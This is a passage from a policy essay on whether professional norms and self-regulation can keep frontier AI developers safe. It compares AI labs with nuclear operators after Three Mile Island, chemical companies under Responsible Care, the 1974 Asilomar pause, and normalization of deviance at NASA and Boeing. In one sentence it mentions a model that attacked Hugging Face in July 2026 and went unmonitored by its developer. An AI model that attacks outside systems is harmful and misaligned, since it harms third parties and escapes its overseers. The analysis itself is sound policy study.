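Resignations are a poor guide to how much influence staff have. People with strong views, savings and little authority are more likely to resign publicly, while someone who can get a release delayed has reason to stay. Pachocki, for example, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). As chief scientist, he could act on that view without quitting. If he talked colleagues out of a dangerous experiment, the public would probably never hear of it.

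Collections of whistleblower cases have a similar bias, because they leave out people who persuaded a manager and didn't need to go further. AIWI followed six named people who had raised concerns. Three of them founded organizations that work on AI accountability, one still works for the same company, and one won a legal case but can't find work. AIWI also found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

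Departures that have nothing to do with safety would provide better evidence. If a committed researcher moves abroad for family reasons and her team's tests then become less thorough, the company has lost someone who upheld the norm, but nobody has protested. We could isolate bargaining power by studying cases in which staff threatened to leave, the company gave way and everyone stayed. Companies' internal records must contain both kinds of case, but outsiders rarely see them.

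The automation of AI research may soon help show whether executives maintain safety practices because they fear losing staff. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research. As AI takes over more of the work, engineers will become easier to replace. If safety practices then weaken even though staff care about safety as much as they do now, executives were probably maintaining them to avoid losing people. If the practices survive, executives may share the staff's norm, or something other than staff pressure may be making them careful.

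## How other hazardous industries regulated themselves

The oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023, so the developers' record is too short to show whether professional norms last. Nuclear operators and chemical companies have regulated their own safety for decades, and biologists once paused a promising line of research. The disasters at NASA and Boeing show how safety can erode even in organizations full of careful engineers.

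### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators couldn't tell from their instruments what was wrong, and part of the reactor core melted. Later that year American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law made them join, but *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980.

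INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it wrote with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to each plant. The team watches crews handle simulated emergencies and compares the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive. It keeps the scores confidential because it thinks staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors.

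A utility that ignores a bad score may have to answer to INPO's board, which consists mainly of other utilities' chief executives. INPO can also suspend the utility's membership. It shares its reports with the utilities' collective insurer, and the results affect premiums. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the utility hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

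Safety improved a great deal. David and colleagues studied 47 nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991, looking at unplanned shutdowns, most of which begin with an equipment failure or an operator's error. The average run between shutdowns of any kind lengthened from 26 days in 1976–79 to 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. After adjusting for factors such as time since refueling, they found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell mostly after 1985, and mainly at the plants that had performed worst. NRC figures show that the average number of unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007.

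It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined so quickly that there were no non-members to compare with. The NRC also became much stricter, and *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in tougher regulation. In the late 1980s, when most of the improvement occurred, the NRC's closer monitoring led several plants to shut for years. But INPO had grown to more than 400 employees by 1985, so the timing fits both explanations.

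The NRC's power also gave utilities a reason to make INPO work. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspections of its management, and how the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. But King and Lenox point out that he also thought INPO benefited from having the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

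Utilities also had a financial reason to support INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that rate, the roughly 530 unplanned shutdowns of 1985 would cost $5.3 billion today, and a tenfold reduction would save nearly $5 billion a year. Even if INPO were responsible for only a tenth of those savings, it would save the industry more than four times its annual budget of about $110 million. Utilities could therefore have supported INPO out of self-interest, without sharing any norm.

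Even with this support, INPO sometimes failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum (2008) argues that a plant that violates NRC rules must already have fallen below INPO's higher standards. If INPO's enforcement had worked, the plant would have corrected its problems before it broke the law.

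### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes like this only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

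Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Members graded their own progress and did not need outside verification. One board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study.

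King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, so it included years before and after the program began. About 130 of these companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest of the industry served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

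Members of Responsible Care started out polluting more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore doesn't establish that the program made its members worse, but it is much better evidence that the program didn't make them improve faster than non-members.

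The comparison with non-members made a big difference to the result because toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. Someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Responsible Care might still have helped by drawing attention to non-members, which improved faster after 1990 than before. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways the study didn't measure, such as preventing accidents.

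*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that can ruin a program like this. One is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like the others. The other is moral hazard, in which a company can reduce its efforts after joining without losing the benefits. Both get worse when outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

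AI safety frameworks have some of the same weaknesses, since developers also set their own targets and mostly grade themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored better than other companies on the White House promises, but King and Lenox's results show why a single set of scores isn't enough to conclude that an industry body improved its members' conduct.

The chemical industry later tightened its program. By 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security program with outside verification. Andrew King believes that his research with Lenox helped bring about reform. He concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programs rely on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks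 on compliance.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

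About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with precautions matched to the danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued rules along these lines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

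As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the pause between the letter and the meeting at Asilomar. NIH's rules can't have been the direct cause, because they came almost two years after the letter. A norm explains the first seven months better than incentives do, although scientists may have acted because they expected rules, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might have to pay for any harm they caused. The letter's signers included several of the people best able to do the experiments, so other researchers had good reason to believe that the leaders in the field would wait.

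Reputation probably helped as well. Biologists review each other's papers and grant applications, so anyone who ignored the letter would have risked rejections as well as embarrassment. This is another incentive that comes from other people's norms.

The pause was also fairly easy to keep. It lasted only months, it covered only some experiments, and hardly any money depended on them. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, opened in 1976. The following year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a type of DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. So researchers didn't always follow even NIH's rules when they were close to a valuable result.

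Asilomar is therefore evidence that norms can restrain leading researchers for a while, but it is weak evidence about whether they can restrain companies with billions of dollars at stake. A closer parallel in AI would be the leading researchers at every developer publicly agreeing to a short pause on a few specified experiments.

### How unsafe practice becomes normal

The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against the launch. They feared that the cold would prevent rubber O-rings from sealing the joints in the boosters. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

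One explanation is that the managers were what scholars call amoral calculators, people who knowingly break a safety rule when the benefits outweigh the likely penalties. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in detail and rejected this explanation. She argued that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because NASA had gradually come to accept damage that it would once have considered alarming. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

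Engineers had found hot gas eroding the O-rings on earlier flights and had recorded it openly. But each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable, and the next launch was easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous, when its supporters should have had to prove that it was safe.

The successful flights were only weak evidence of safety. The *Challenger* disaster happened on the shuttle program's 25th mission. If the chance of disaster had been 4% on every flight, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%. If the chance had been only 0.1%, the probability would have been 98%. The successes were therefore only about 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk, which wasn't enough to dismiss physical damage to a vital part.

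Normalization of deviance calls for different remedies from amoral calculation. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $10 million, and an accident would cost it $1 billion. A manager who correctly puts the chance of an accident at 0.5% expects to lose $5 million, so he takes the shortcut. A $2 billion fine for causing an accident would raise his expected loss to $15 million and deter him. But if years without an accident have persuaded a team that the chance is 0.1%, it expects to lose only $3 million even with the fine, so it still takes the shortcut.

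The Boeing 737 MAX is a more mixed case. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing modified an old design, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new plane and spared airlines expensive pilot training. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down. It gave MCAS a minor role at first, then made it more powerful while letting it rely on a single sensor. Each change seemed acceptable to the people who assessed it. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

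Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers. All this fits Vaughan's theory. But in 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. People have less reason to hide something they think is normal, so the deception Boeing admitted to looks more like calculation than drift, and both can evidently occur in the same company.

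### Are AI developers drifting?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four causes of drift and finds all of them at frontier developers:

- Pressure to produce makes people treat safety work as an obstacle. For AI developers, this pressure comes from rival companies and from competition between the United States and China.
- Success gives false assurance. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes both the model and the tests look better than they are.
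- Information gets stuck. Safety researchers may discover a problem that never reaches the people who decide on a release, even if nobody is hiding it.
- Outside oversight weakens. Developers write their own safety frameworks and judge whether they have followed them, much as Boeing helped to certify its own planes.

According to the paper, NASA and Boeing at least started from mature standards, while AI developers are still developing theirs. If so, what AI developers ordinarily do can become the standard before anyone knows whether it is safe. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the theory, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

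The weakest part of the argument is the choice of cases. The paper studies *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators documented them exceptionally well, but that documentation exists because each ended in disaster. If 80 organizations showed all four causes of drift and three of them had a disaster, a researcher who studied only those three would find the four causes every time. The researcher might not realize that the other 77 had the same problems without a disaster.

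The paper acknowledges that its cases show how drift works, not how often it ends badly. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Finding drift in so many industries makes it more plausible that AI developers drift too, but it also makes drift a poor predictor of disaster, since the great majority of flights and nuclear plants are safe. Even so, a disaster at three organizations out of 80 would be far too many if one AI disaster could kill millions of people.

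Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators search the records for warnings after a disaster, and any large organization has plenty. NASA's engineers must have raised many other concerns that never led to an accident. We would need to compare the O-ring warning with those to know whether it should have stood out.

The paper proposes a way to distinguish drift from learning. If developers are learning, they should revise their safety rules when they get new information about safety. If they are drifting, they should loosen the rules after competitive events, and provisions about competitors should become more firmly established. So far, OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's broader exception for rivals look like drift, while OpenAI's much wider monitoring after its accident looks like learning. The test is hard to apply when a rival releases a powerful new model, because the release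 is both a competitive event and new information about what AI can do.

A safety team can protect a company from drift only if it has the power to stop a launch. NASA's engineers knew about the O-rings and wrote reports on them, but their knowledge did not prevent NASA's mistakes. Many staff at AI developers also study how AI could go wrong, and some of the companies publicize the risks themselves. This awareness might help them avoid similar mistakes if their safety teams have that power.

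### When professional norms held

The table compares the three attempts at self-regulation with the position of frontier developers.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Genetic engineers, 1974–75 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would one member's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, but rivals may gain customers |
| Could others check compliance? | Yes, through inspections | Not reliably | Partly, in a small field | Partly, through outside evaluators |
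| How strong was competition? | Weak | Strong | Strong for credit, weak for money | Very strong |
| Could an outsider punish a breach? | Yes, the NRC and insurers | Not for breaking the codes | Not until 1976 | Only for some duties, in some places |
| Did self-regulation work? | Mostly, with the NRC's help | No clear benefit | Yes, for a short time | Too early to tell |

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, doubted that other industries could copy it. He pointed out in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that utilities shared a single terrible crisis, served different regions, used nearly identical technology and had no secrets to protect from each other. An engineer from one plant could therefore inspect another without helping a competitor, and a utility couldn't take its neighbor's customers by skimping on safety.

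AI developers share few of these advantages. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Their technology changes too quickly for one set of detailed standards to last long. OpenAI's sales grew faster in the quarter of its worst accidents, so AI executives have less reason than nuclear utility executives to fear that one company's failure will ruin the whole industry. A much worse accident could change that, but it might then be too late to learn from it.

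Outside evaluators can make up for some of this because they can inspect a developer without passing its secrets to a rival, but someone still has to act on what they find. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could give outsiders some of the information they need, but developers will behave like nuclear operators only if poor audit results have consequences for them.

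Self-regulation should also work better for dangers that hurt a company's own business, as emergency shutdowns do, than for dangers that mostly threaten strangers. Safeguards against biological weapons would have to depend more on a norm alone, as self-regulation did for a few months in 1974.

New reactor companies also test Ellis's explanation. They are more like AI developers than the old utilities were, because they compete with one another and use different designs. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and many are years from generating electricity. But the norm that followed Three Mile Island evidently hasn't spread automatically to companies that didn't experience the accident.

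Reduced oversight may soon test how much safety at the established plants depends on the regulator. The NRC is planning fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* warns that recent developments have also challenged the NRC's independence. If safety at these plants declines as oversight shrinks, INPO probably depended on the NRC more than its members thought. If safety holds, the industry's norms could be the reason, but so could the insurers or the $10 million cost of a shutdown.
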